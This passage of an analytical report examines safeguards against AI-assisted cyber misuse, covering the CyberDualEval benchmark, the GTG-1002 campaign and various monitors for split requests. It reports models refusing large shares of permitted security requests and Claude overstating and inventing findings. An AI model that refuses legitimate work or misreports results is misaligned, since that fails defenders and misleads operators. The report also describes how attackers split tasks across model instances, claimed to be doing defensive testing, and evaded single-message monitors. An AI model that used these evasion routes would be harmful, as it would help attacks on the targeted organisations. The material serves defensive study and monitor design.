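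This is a good argument against trusting a request because it comes with a harmless explanation, or with none. It is a weaker argument for ignoring stated purpose altogether, because few people falsely claim to be planning a crime. A developer could count a stated bad purpose against a request without counting a stated good one in its favour, since a good purpose is easy to fake. One pair of requests also can't show how often an opening changes a model's decision.

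The ratings are imprecise. The experts disagreed about how much skill some tasks need, and Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings highly subjective and would rather base them on usage data. In the Windows example, they describe the request as having meaningful defensive relevance in the text but rate its defensive benefit as negligible in the table. Technical Complexity also measures the expertise in the answer, not how much the user gains from it. An apprentice-level answer may greatly increase what a beginner can do but add nothing for a professional. Linder and colleagues suggest measuring this gain in future, but that would require knowing something about the user.

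The framework's main weakness is that it can miss split requests. Suppose a policy refuses any answer that would provide more than a quarter of the help needed for an attack. Five answers that each provide a fifth would all pass, and together they would provide all of it. Linder and colleagues concede that this could happen even if the developer knew that every request came from the same user, as long as the developer rated each request separately. They call their framework "necessary but not sufficient" and say that developers also need controls that assess requests together.

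### How much work an answer leaves

*CyberDualEval*, a benchmark published in November 2026 (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues), focuses on the work that remains after a model answers. It divides each of 430 tasks, drawn from known software flaws and security competitions, into three phases. In the first, the model explains a flaw in some code. In the second, it writes a proof of concept that demonstrates the flaw. In the third, it writes an exploit that uses the flaw to do something unauthorised, such as reading private data. The benchmark counts every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky.

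The proofs of concept lie in between. Some only crash a program, while others are nearly finished attacks. Three security experts rated each one on a four-level Task Weaponization Score, assuming the model answers correctly and adds nothing extra.

| Level | What the answer provides | Who could finish the attack | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw is real and reachable | An expert exploit developer | 99 |
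| 2 | A limited effect that helps with further work | A seasoned vulnerability researcher | 58 |
| 3 | A dangerous capability that still needs engineering | An experienced offensive security engineer | 80 |
| 4 | Unauthorised impact, at once or after trivial changes | A competent engineer or basic operator | 193 |

In the main results, levels 1 and 2 count as safe and levels 3 and 4 as risky, which gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

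The experts often disagreed. Two experts gave the same level in 52.5% of comparisons and came within one level of each other in 86.8%. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.615. In 17.6% of comparisons, the two experts were on opposite sides of the line between safe and risky, so a model that gets one of these requests "wrong" may be agreeing with a qualified expert.

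Saebo and colleagues checked the score by directly measuring how much a partial result helps. They asked two open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to write exploits, with and without a working proof of concept to start from.

| Level of the proof of concept | Model | Successes without it | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| 3 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
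| 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| 4 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

This is misuse uplift for a single intermediate answer. A level 4 proof of concept added 41 points for DeepSeek, while a level 3 one added 12.5. For MiMo, level 4 added only 19 points and level 3 added 29, because MiMo could already complete most of the level 4 tasks unaided. So the score is a reasonable guide to how close an answer comes to an attack, but what the answer adds depends on what the recipient can already do. Both models also used far fewer tokens when they had the proof of concept, which success rates don't capture.

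Saebo and colleagues then tested ten models on all three phases. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models together refused only 15 times in 3,870 attempts.

No model was good at telling mild proofs of concept from dangerous ones. The five strict models refused every proof of concept, including the 157 at levels 1 and 2. The benchmark's main score adds the share of safe requests answered to the share of risky requests refused and subtracts 1, so a model that always refuses or always complies scores 0. A rule that allows every analysis and refuses everything else would score 0.733. The closest model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724, which suggests that its safeguards followed something close to that rule.

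Providers' filters or automatic switches to another model accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, so the models themselves decided hardly any of them. The results are therefore good evidence about safety classifiers but provide very little evidence about refusal training.

A refusal can also come too late. GPT-6 Astra's refusals were almost all immediate, but Claude Opus 4.8 used about 247,000 tokens on average before it was blocked. In 12 cases, involving Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the model had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace. A benchmark that counts only refusals would count these cases as successes for the safeguards.

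In a smaller test with five models, Saebo and colleagues added ordinary explanations of why the user was asking. Three models barely changed, one answered fewer safe requests and one refused fewer risky ones. The student competition study also found slight evidence that explaining oneself could lead to more refusals. These results favour judging a request mainly by its content, since a stated purpose makes some models refuse more and others refuse less.

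On the risky requests that the researchers could check automatically, the open-weight models succeeded 59% to 64% of the time. A wrongdoer refused by a closed model can use one of them instead, so for tasks like these, a refusal prevents much less harm than the danger of the request suggests. However, the tasks all come from existing flaws and challenges. Closed models might add much more help with flaws that nobody has found yet, which this benchmark can't measure.

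The score also treats finding and explaining a flaw as safe by definition, so Fable 5's refusal to review code in June 2026 would have counted as an error. That agrees with Moussouris's view of the dispute but doesn't independently support it. Like the five-dimension framework, the score can miss harm that builds up across requests, because it rates each request separately and most tests began each phase without context from the last. When GPT-5.6 Terra carried its context from phase to phase on 50 tasks, its correct refusals of risky requests fell by 3.9 points and its success on them rose by 6.

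### The GTG-1002 campaign

Attackers have used split requests in real attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

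The group's software divided the operation into technical tasks for separate instances of Claude. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the instances lacked the context that would have revealed its purpose. The operators also claimed to be doing defensive testing for real security companies. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts.

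Linder and colleagues attribute this to judging requests one at a time, rather than to a wrong rating on any one of their dimensions. A request might contribute little by itself and still supply a decisive part of the attack. That fits Anthropic's description, but the public account doesn't include the requests, so outsiders can't check this by rating them.

The uplift is even harder to establish. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but that share doesn't measure what the group gained. A well-funded group might have carried out the same intrusions with more staff, in which case the gain was mainly in speed and cost. The operation relied mostly on widely available security tools. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results, and any estimate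 of the uplift would have to subtract that effort.

Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have caused without it. The company looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Researchers use similar definitions, but investigators can't rerun a real attack without the model, so they have to estimate the harm without AI from experience of earlier attacks.

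According to the same report, GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to every class of actor that Anthropic investigated, from state services to individuals. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, and it can see only the use of its own models. The cases are therefore evidence that the method has spread, but not of how common it is or how much extra harm it has caused.

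## Detecting a purpose spread over many messages

Anthropic noticed the GTG-1002 campaign through its sustained activity, which a monitor that checks one message at a time can't detect. To detect a split request, a monitor has to check more than the latest message, and its developer has to decide how much more to include.

In the library example, the three questions about the suspects might arrive in one conversation, in three conversations on different days, or from the accounts of three friends. To connect them, a monitor would need to read the whole conversation, the account's history, or the activity of several accounts, respectively. Reading more lets it connect more split requests, but takes more computing and exposes more harmless text to inspection.

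### Rereading the conversation

A sequential monitor re-evaluates the conversation each time a message arrives. When the reader asks a third question about the suspects, the monitor evaluates all three questions together.

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026) tests this design. Its dataset contains 4,634 tasks, including questions, image requests and jobs for agents, each with a version split into harmless-looking parts. Without a monitor, GPT-4o carried out most of the split versions. A small language model with a carefully written prompt, used as the monitor, reached a defence rate of 93%, higher than Meta's classifier Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. The paper calls guarding against split requests with such monitors "surprisingly easy" and reports a 90% cut in cost and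 a 50% cut in delay.

A defence rate is hard to interpret without a false positive rate, because a monitor that blocked everything would have a perfect defence rate. As a partial check, Pramod and colleagues ran nine monitor prompts from that paper on their own transcripts, with Google's open model Gemma 4 as the monitor. With five of the prompts, the monitor caught 93% to 95% of the harmful split-request transcripts and flagged at most 10% of the harmless ones.

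The other four prompts couldn't meet the 10% limit. With these prompts, the monitor gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of the harmless transcripts, and no threshold can separate transcripts with the same score. When a Qwen model served as the monitor, only two of the nine prompts had this problem. So the main result holds on different material, but it depends on the prompt and the monitor model.

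Rereading also takes much more computation as a conversation grows. Suppose a conversation has 40 messages of 200 tokens each. Reading every message once takes 8,000 tokens. Rereading the whole conversation so far at each message takes 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 164,000 tokens, about 20 times as many. Doubling the number of messages would roughly quadruple that total. Pramod and colleagues note that the gap is smaller in practice, partly because a monitor need not run at every message. A developer can also use a smaller model. In their tests, sequential monitors kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on split requests even with a 2-billion-parameter model.

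### Keeping an account's most suspicious messages

A sequential monitor can't help if a user asks each question in a new conversation. Brown and colleagues, who measured misuse uplift with questions that weak models couldn't answer, also tested what a developer could detect in that case.

The first test used single messages. Llama Guard 3, a small classifier, had to distinguish parts of questions that safe models refuse from parts of questions that they answer. Its AUC was only 0.60, rising to 0.76 after training on a fifth of the test material. That training favoured the defence, since a real developer rarely has a sample of an attacker's messages. However, the harmless messages also came from questions about hazardous subjects, which made them harder to tell from the harmful ones than ordinary traffic would be.

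Brown and colleagues then built a stateful monitor, which tracks each user's messages over time. It scores every message and keeps the most suspicious ones, up to 30 from a history of as many as 400. A language model uses these together to classify whether the account is misusing the service. If the model flags the account, the service refuses the account's later requests.

Judging each user's messages together, rather than one at a time, raised the AUC of the small trained classifier only from 0.76 to 0.79, but raised that of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, from 0.71 to 0.86. The small classifier also had the earlier messages but made little use of them.

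An example with invented figures shows why weak signals are worth collecting. Suppose a certain kind of question makes up 2% of the messages from people planning harm and 1% of everyone else's. Each such question then doubles the odds that its sender is planning harm. If those odds start at 1 to 10,000, one question raises them only to 1 to 5,000, but ten raise them to about 1 to 10.

That calculation assumes that the questions are independent, which they usually aren't. A student writing an essay on the shipwreck asks ten questions about the suspects because of the essay, so the tenth adds almost no evidence beyond the first. Similarly, a penetration tester asks one alarming question after another as part of the job. A monitor that only counted suspicious messages would greatly overestimate the danger from both. A language model that reads the messages together may recognise the essay or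 the job that explains them.

Another weakness of Brown and colleagues' design is that a message has to look somewhat suspicious by itself to be among the 30. The question about keys to the lamp room might never be included. Precision also falls when misuse is a small share of an account's traffic. In their detailed results, more than four in five flags were wrong at settings that caught 90% of the harmful cases.

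### Linking activity across accounts

Some of the same researchers later tried to detect a purpose spread over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a monitor that works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request, along with its conversation, a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A program turns the conversation into an embedding and compares it with the average embeddings of existing groups of similar conversations. It adds the conversation to the nearest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
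3. Each group keeps its most suspicious conversations, whichever accounts they came from.
4. If the new request is very suspicious by itself, or if the highest scores in its group add up to more than a set limit, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse.

Comparing a request with group averages takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation, and few requests reach the fourth step. The monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

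The researchers hid simulated attacks among harmless conversations, which outnumbered the harmful ones by 10 or 100 to 1. The standard monitor in the table reads one conversation at a time and uses the same language model.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
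| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor did better in both settings, though it missed about a third of the attacks in the harder one. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, so the monitor caught some attacks only after the attacker had made progress. On average, the stateful monitor detected attacks about 30% earlier than the standard one. Part of that gain comes from catching more attacks, because the researchers scored a missed attack as running undetected to its end.

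Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found, among other things, that ambiguous conversations stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false positives, so the researchers changed the design. The monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because people tend to try variants of the same idea in several sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say the monitor helps with distributed misuse but doesn't solve it.

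The false positive rates probably make it look more accurate than it is, because the harmless conversations came from records of coding agents and web tasks, which suggests that few involved security work. Even a rate of 1.47% would mean about 400 refusals in 27,200 harmless conversations, a number the researchers give as an example.

Grouping by similarity introduces a new error, which is mistaking many people for one. If 30 members of the reading group each ask one question about the suspects, their accounts together look like one reader who has split a request 30 ways. A class of security students working on the same exercise would look similar, and their messages would also get higher suspicion scores. The language model in the last step may correctly identify a class, but the tests didn't include one.

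### When a conversation becomes harmful

Most tests of monitors measure only whether a flag appeared somewhere in a harmful conversation. Timing also matters when an agent can send emails and change files, because nobody can retrieve stolen data once the agent has sent it. Pramod and colleagues therefore built a benchmark that also scores when the flag appears. It has about 6,200 agent transcripts covering split requests and prompt injections, with harmless transcripts and refusals for comparison. They tested 17 monitor configurations on it.

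Their central idea is the harm window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the action that completes the whole goal. Suppose the library assistant can send emails, and a reader wants it to spoil the novel for the entire reading group. In message 5 the assistant drafts a note that names the culprit. In message 9 it says it will send the note to one member, and does so. In message 14 it says it will email everyone else, and in message 15 it does so. The window runs from message 9 to message 15. The draft doesn't open it, because an unsent draft spoils nothing. A first flag at message 5 is early, and one at message 16 is late.

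In the benchmark, the median window for a split request is 10 messages long. For a prompt injection it is only 2, because the agent acts on the planted instruction as soon as it reads it.

The table shows results for four of the monitors on split requests, with Gemma 4 as the monitoring model. The last two columns show results when a monitor may flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
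|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation | The intent behind the tasks | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes selected from the conversation | The agent's conduct | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

All four monitors score well on AUC, but even the one with the best timing raises its first flag inside the window in only half of the harmful transcripts. Having the monitor judge the agent's action improves the timing considerably and lowers AUC by less than 0.01. It also raises the same monitor's AUC on prompt injections from 0.52 to 0.985.

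Almost all of the mistimed flags were early, which is much less serious than being late. The researchers inspected 21 early flags and found that only one came before the transcript contained anything harmful. Many of the others fell on preparatory steps. The monitor that judges intent often flagged the user's request immediately before the agent agreed to it. Such flags earn no credit on the benchmark, though a developer might think this an ideal moment to step in. When the researchers allowed flags up to four messages early, the share with acceptable timing rose by 14 to 27 percentage points across five monitors.

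The start of the window is also uncertain. A language model chose it for each split-request transcript, and a second model from another company picked the same message in 27 of the 40 transcripts it labelled. A monitor can therefore lose credit for a flag that another judge would have called timely. Scores can also be too high, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same harmless transcripts on which they measured false positives. Choosing it on separate transcripts lowered Gemma's timing score by about 12 points on average.

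These monitors may still help stop harm, but their timing scores show that a monitor can correctly judge a conversation harmful without identifying where it went wrong. Imprecise timing matters most when a flag halts the agent automatically, because a flag raised ten messages early may interrupt work that would have stayed harmless.

The monitor in the first row has a high AUC even though it reads only a single message, and Brown and colleagues got only 0.60 from single messages. Their classifier read the user's messages, whereas this monitor reads what the agent says and does, which may reveal a harmful plan even if the user's wording doesn't. The transcripts may also make detection too easy, because the model that wrote the agent's side had been told the user's overall goal and sometimes began working towards it before the user's requests called for it.

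The monitors also raised false alarms when the agent refused. Pramod and colleagues edited copies of the harmful transcripts so that the agent refuses at the point where it would first have committed to harm. With most monitoring models, the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The monitor that judges intent usually gave the refusal message itself a score between 8 and 9.3 out of 10.

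Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on what the developer will do with it. If the flag is meant to stop a harmful action, it is pointless, because the agent has already refused. If the developer is looking for accounts that keep trying, a refused request is useful evidence. A developer who uses one monitor for both purposes will penalise some people for requests that did no harm.

### Monitoring activity inside the model

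All of these monitors use a second language model to process text, which takes a lot of computation if done at every step of a long task. A probe takes less because it is a very small classifier that uses the numbers the main model already computes for each token. OpenAI's classifiers that monitor internal activity are of this general type.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters for Beam, a model with 501 billion. At each token, the probe updates a compact summary of the conversation so far and produces a new score. The score can therefore reflect earlier messages without the probe rereading them, and the computation per token stays the same however long the conversation gets.

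The probe was trained on agent transcripts that a language model had divided into more than a million labelled chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation. In the main test, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large Chinese model that read the text, caught 72.7%. The researchers had set both to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts in a separate sample, and in the main test the probe flagged 5.44%. Beam's output slowed by 0.6% when the probe had one extra processor and 64 people were using the service at once.

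The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, about a tenth of its false positive rate in the main test. The rate depends on the kind of traffic. The harmless transcripts in the main test were deliberately challenging, so a security team should expect a rate closer to the higher figure.

Alfano and colleagues also found that probes trained with a label for each chunk were better at finding the harmful part of a transcript, while probes trained with one label for the whole transcript were better at detecting whether it contained any harm. Detection became less accurate later in long transcripts, and longer sessions gave the probe more chances to raise a false alarm.

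The comparison with Kimi K3 is biased towards the probe. The labels came from asking a language model a series of policy questions. The probe was trained on over a million labels produced this way, while Kimi K3 was given only a written policy. The test also left out chunks that this procedure couldn't label clearly. Those are likely to include many dual-use cases, so 93.1% probably overstates how well the probe would do on the requests that people find hardest to judge.

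### How rare misuse affects the flags

Monitors of whole accounts, like classifiers of single requests, have lower precision when misuse is rare. If a service has a million accounts and one in 10,000 is misusing it, a monitor that catches 90% of the misusing accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 90 misusing accounts and about 10,000 others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
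| Misusing accounts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other accounts | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of 10,089 flagged accounts, 90 are misusing the service, a precision of 0.9%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, roughly a hundredth of the rate assumed in the example.

The monitors in the benchmark fall far short of that. When Pramod and colleagues lowered the limit on false positives from 10% to 2%, five of the six combinations of their three main monitors and two threats had no usable threshold with Gemma 4, because too many harmless transcripts had the top score.

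A developer can have a second monitor check the 10,089 flagged accounts. If it has the same error rates as the first, it keeps 81 of the misusing accounts and about 100 of the others, which raises precision to 45%. This is why some systems use a monitor that needs little compute to pass a few cases to a more careful one. But precision reaches 45% only if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If the first flagged a penetration tester because the work looks like an attack, the second may well do the same, and precision will be lower.

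A false-flag rate also depends on whether it counts sessions or users. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.56% of sessions, and each session carries the same independent risk, someone who has 100 sessions in a year has a 43% chance of at least one false flag. In practice the flags would probably fall repeatedly on fewer people, since the same kind of work sets off the monitor each time. Some security professionals would be wrongly flagged every week, while most users would never notice the monitor.

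One in 10,000 is an assumption. Outsiders don't know the real share, and developers can count only the misuse they find. But unless misuse is far more common than that, a flag from a monitor like this one is weak grounds for banning an account, though it justifies a closer look.

### Stored data

A monitor can't connect today's message with last week's unless some information from last week has been kept. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", a description that fits best when the monitor tracks users across conversations.

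Many businesses had arranged for AI developers to keep none of their text after answering, an arrangement known as zero data retention. On June 9, 2026, the day Fable 5 came out, Anthropic stopped offering this by default for its most capable models. It now keeps prompts and answers for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. As of November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six Fable and Mythos models under this rule. Consumer accounts saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

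By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and each viewing is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

The exception means that flagged text is kept longer and may be read by a person. If only one flag in a hundred is right, as in the base-rate example, nearly all the people affected have done nothing wrong.

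OpenAI kept zero data retention but acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that the existing safeguards for customers who use it evaluate each interaction individually, so they would miss a request split across several. To close this gap, the company announced a system called Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), software looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or answers. The text stays on the customer's systems, or with OpenAI in encrypted form under keys the customer controls.

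Anthropic has taken a similar approach. Sholto Douglas, a member of its technical staff, wrote that unusual activity is "much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour", according to The Stack. He said the company was working with more than 100 customers on a system that would keep the data on the customers' own infrastructure. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-sector group that includes several of the largest American banks helped set the requirements. They wanted to know who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could detect, and when a person might look at the data.

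Moving the data doesn't end the monitoring, because software still has to read the unencrypted text to score it, wherever the text is stored. The customer gains control over who else can read it, but that control has limits. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

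Customer-held storage may also make some misuse harder to detect. It suits a monitor that follows activity within one organisation, but a monitor that links accounts across organisations, as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues propose, would need each organisation's system to share some information about its users' messages. Neither company's announcement explains how that would work.

Until its new system is ready, Anthropic lets some eligible businesses use the Fable models without data retention for their own internal applications, though its real-time classifiers still apply. The exception suggests that Anthropic will accept weaker monitoring of activity over time when it knows who the customer is.

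Storing less text is another option. The stateful monitor of Brown and colleagues needs only an account's 30 most suspicious messages. But those are the messages a user would least want anyone else to read, and they look worse without the ordinary conversation around them.

### Reliance on stable accounts

An account's history is useful only if the account corresponds to one person or group. Brown and colleagues assume this but acknowledge that a determined attacker could use several accounts. They argue that opening accounts takes effort and new means of payment, that rotating between them may look unusual, and that developers could make this tactic harder by checking identities. They also point to GTG-1002, an operation that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning accounts.

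That case suggests that bans can interrupt a campaign, but the public description doesn't say how the group spread its work across accounts or how soon it could have returned. Identity checks are meant to make monitoring more accurate. They would help against casual misuse but do less against a well-funded group, which can pay for convincing identities. They would also require every honest user to hand over more personal information, adding to the privacy users already lose through monitoring.

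The opposite problem is that one account can serve many people. A company that builds a product on a developer's model may send thousands of customers' messages through a single account. A monitor that judges the account as a whole could mistake harmless questions from different customers for parts of one split request, and blocking the account would cut off every customer. To avoid that, the company would have to tell the developer which messages came from the same customer.

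## Where developers draw the line, and who may cross it

A monitor has to guess a user's purpose from text. Developers can rely less on that guess if they decide which kinds of security work a model will do for anyone and check the identity of people who want it to do more. By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had programmes that gave approved defenders access to capabilities withheld from the public.

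### Four categories of use

After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic listed the four categories of security work that it trains the model's classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block it for now |
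| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow it |

Anthropic's prohibited category includes some things that defenders regularly do, such as hiding from security software to test whether it works, because these activities can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. In general, Anthropic puts an activity in this category if help with it would benefit attackers far more than defenders.

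Whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and who has authorised it, and a model can't verify either from the request. Anthropic said it expected to block this work until it could better limit access to people it knew to be legitimate.

Finding flaws can be high-risk or low-risk, depending on whether other models could find the same ones. Anthropic's severity scale uses the same comparison to rate capability gain, with the same baseline that changes over time. This comparison is difficult for a classifier to make. The request alone doesn't show how obscure a flaw is, because nobody has found the flaw yet, and even a classifier that also has the answer needs information about what other models can do.

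Like other schemes that rate requests one at a time, this one can miss a split request, since each part could be harmless debugging or log analysis.

### Moving the boundary

Anthropic illustrates its classifiers with a line running from clearly harmless requests on the left to clearly harmful ones on the right. The classifier blocks everything to the right of a boundary, including a safety margin just past it where requests are probably harmless.

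Suppose the line runs from 0 to 10, and a service receives 1,000 harmless requests and 50 harmful ones. Most of the harmless requests lie near 0 and most of the harmful ones near 10, but the groups overlap in the middle. These invented figures show what happens as the developer moves the boundary to the left:

| Boundary | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 10 |
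| 6 | 4 | 40 |
| 4 | 1 | 100 |

Moving the boundary from 8 to 6 stops six more harmful requests but blocks 30 more harmless ones, or five for each harmful request stopped. Moving it from 6 to 4 stops only three more harmful requests and blocks another 60 harmless ones, or 20 for each. The ratio rises because harmful requests become rarer and harmless ones more common towards the left.

Whether the second move is worthwhile depends on what the model could do for an attacker. Interrupting 20 programmers may be justified to stop an attack on a hospital, but not to withhold something that any search engine provides. Developers therefore have good reason to set different boundaries for different models. Opus 5 finds flaws at nearly the rate of Mythos 5 but is much worse at writing exploits. For this reason, Anthropic made Opus 5's classifiers less restrictive than Fable 5's and expected about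 85% fewer interventions, SecurityWeek reports. Opus 5 is allowed to look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs.

To reduce both errors at once, a developer needs a classifier that separates the two groups better, or information that the request doesn't contain.

Progress has been uneven across subjects. In August 2026 Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests. For security work, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* still tells users to expect Fable to hand many requests to an older model. The company's billing rules suggest that it knows its security classifiers are less accurate. It charges for some requests blocked before the model answers, but only in the categories with the fewest false positives, which don't include cybersecurity.

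### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

The Cyber Verification Program relaxes the safeguards for security professionals Anthropic has approved. It used to have a single level of access, but the rules in *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on October 6, 2026, set out three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised high-risk testing of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
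| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

All three tiers include recent Mythos models as well as Opus and Sonnet. In June, only a few Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. Now an individual researcher with a paid account can apply to use its successors for defensive work.

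An individual applicant needs an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants also need evidence of their work, which for a testing firm can be a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither can qualify if it has been registered for a year, has at least two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

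Every tier still prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose, while it requires documents to support a good purpose.

This list is shorter than Fable 5's prohibited category. For example, Fable 5's classifiers should block all malware development, but Red Team Access covers offensive tools, which can include some of the same software. So even some of the public model's strictest limits seem to depend partly on who is asking.

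Approved users normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. Other approved users face less blocking but more monitoring, which makes sense because checking a user's identity doesn't show what they will do later.

Anthropic also gives customers some of the benefits of Mythos without letting them prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. In Claude Security, the company's scanning product, Mythos 5 checks a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. Customers can't send the model an indirect or split request because they can't write to it. But a list of flaws would help an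 attacker too, so this is safe only if customers scan their own code.

### OpenAI and Google

In February 2026, OpenAI started a pilot programme that its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes as based on identity and trust. The programme now has two tiers. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue is for work such as incident response and malware analysis, and Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled research into flaws. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

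The difference between the tiers matters more with newer models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards except for organisations approved for Red. An independent researcher can therefore pass OpenAI's checks and still face the same restrictions as the public on its newest flagship. Anthropic, by contrast, lets individuals with Defense Access use Mythos 5.2.

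OpenAI leaves the relaxed safeguards off until an administrator enables them and, in its coding app, until the user switches them on for a request. This reduces the chance that someone uses them by accident. Approval doesn't include zero data retention, and customers can't pass their access on to anyone else.

Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* pairs a separate security model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, with CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives early access to organisations Google considers high-priority defenders, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners may give access only to their own security teams and must track what those employees do. They may carry out dual-use work, such as authorised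 attack simulations. The programme is for organisations, so it isn't open to researchers working alone.

### What verification adds and whom it leaves out

Suppose that 1,000 people want help writing exploits, and 50 of them plan an attack. Blocking everyone stops the 50 attackers but also turns away 950 legitimate users. If a verification programme approves 800 of the legitimate users and mistakenly approves two attackers, it blocks 48 attackers and only 150 legitimate users. A rule based only on what people request could not achieve this, because both groups make the same kinds of requests.

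Independent researchers would be more likely than employees of large companies to be among the 150 people turned away in this example, because they may lack the registration number, managed devices and staff to fill in forms that a large company already has. Both Anthropic and OpenAI reserve their offensive tiers for organisations, although individuals also write exploits to demonstrate flaws they have found. A researcher who publishes under a pseudonym also has to reveal their legal identity to the developer. OpenAI says its requirements for individuals include identity verification and hardware security keys.

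Sometimes the checks fail. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported that OpenAI's programme kept rejecting their personal application even though the identity check had succeeded. The researcher said that support staff couldn't escalate the case, and that Anthropic had verified them instantly. We can't tell from one complaint how common this is, but it shows why applicants need a way to appeal.

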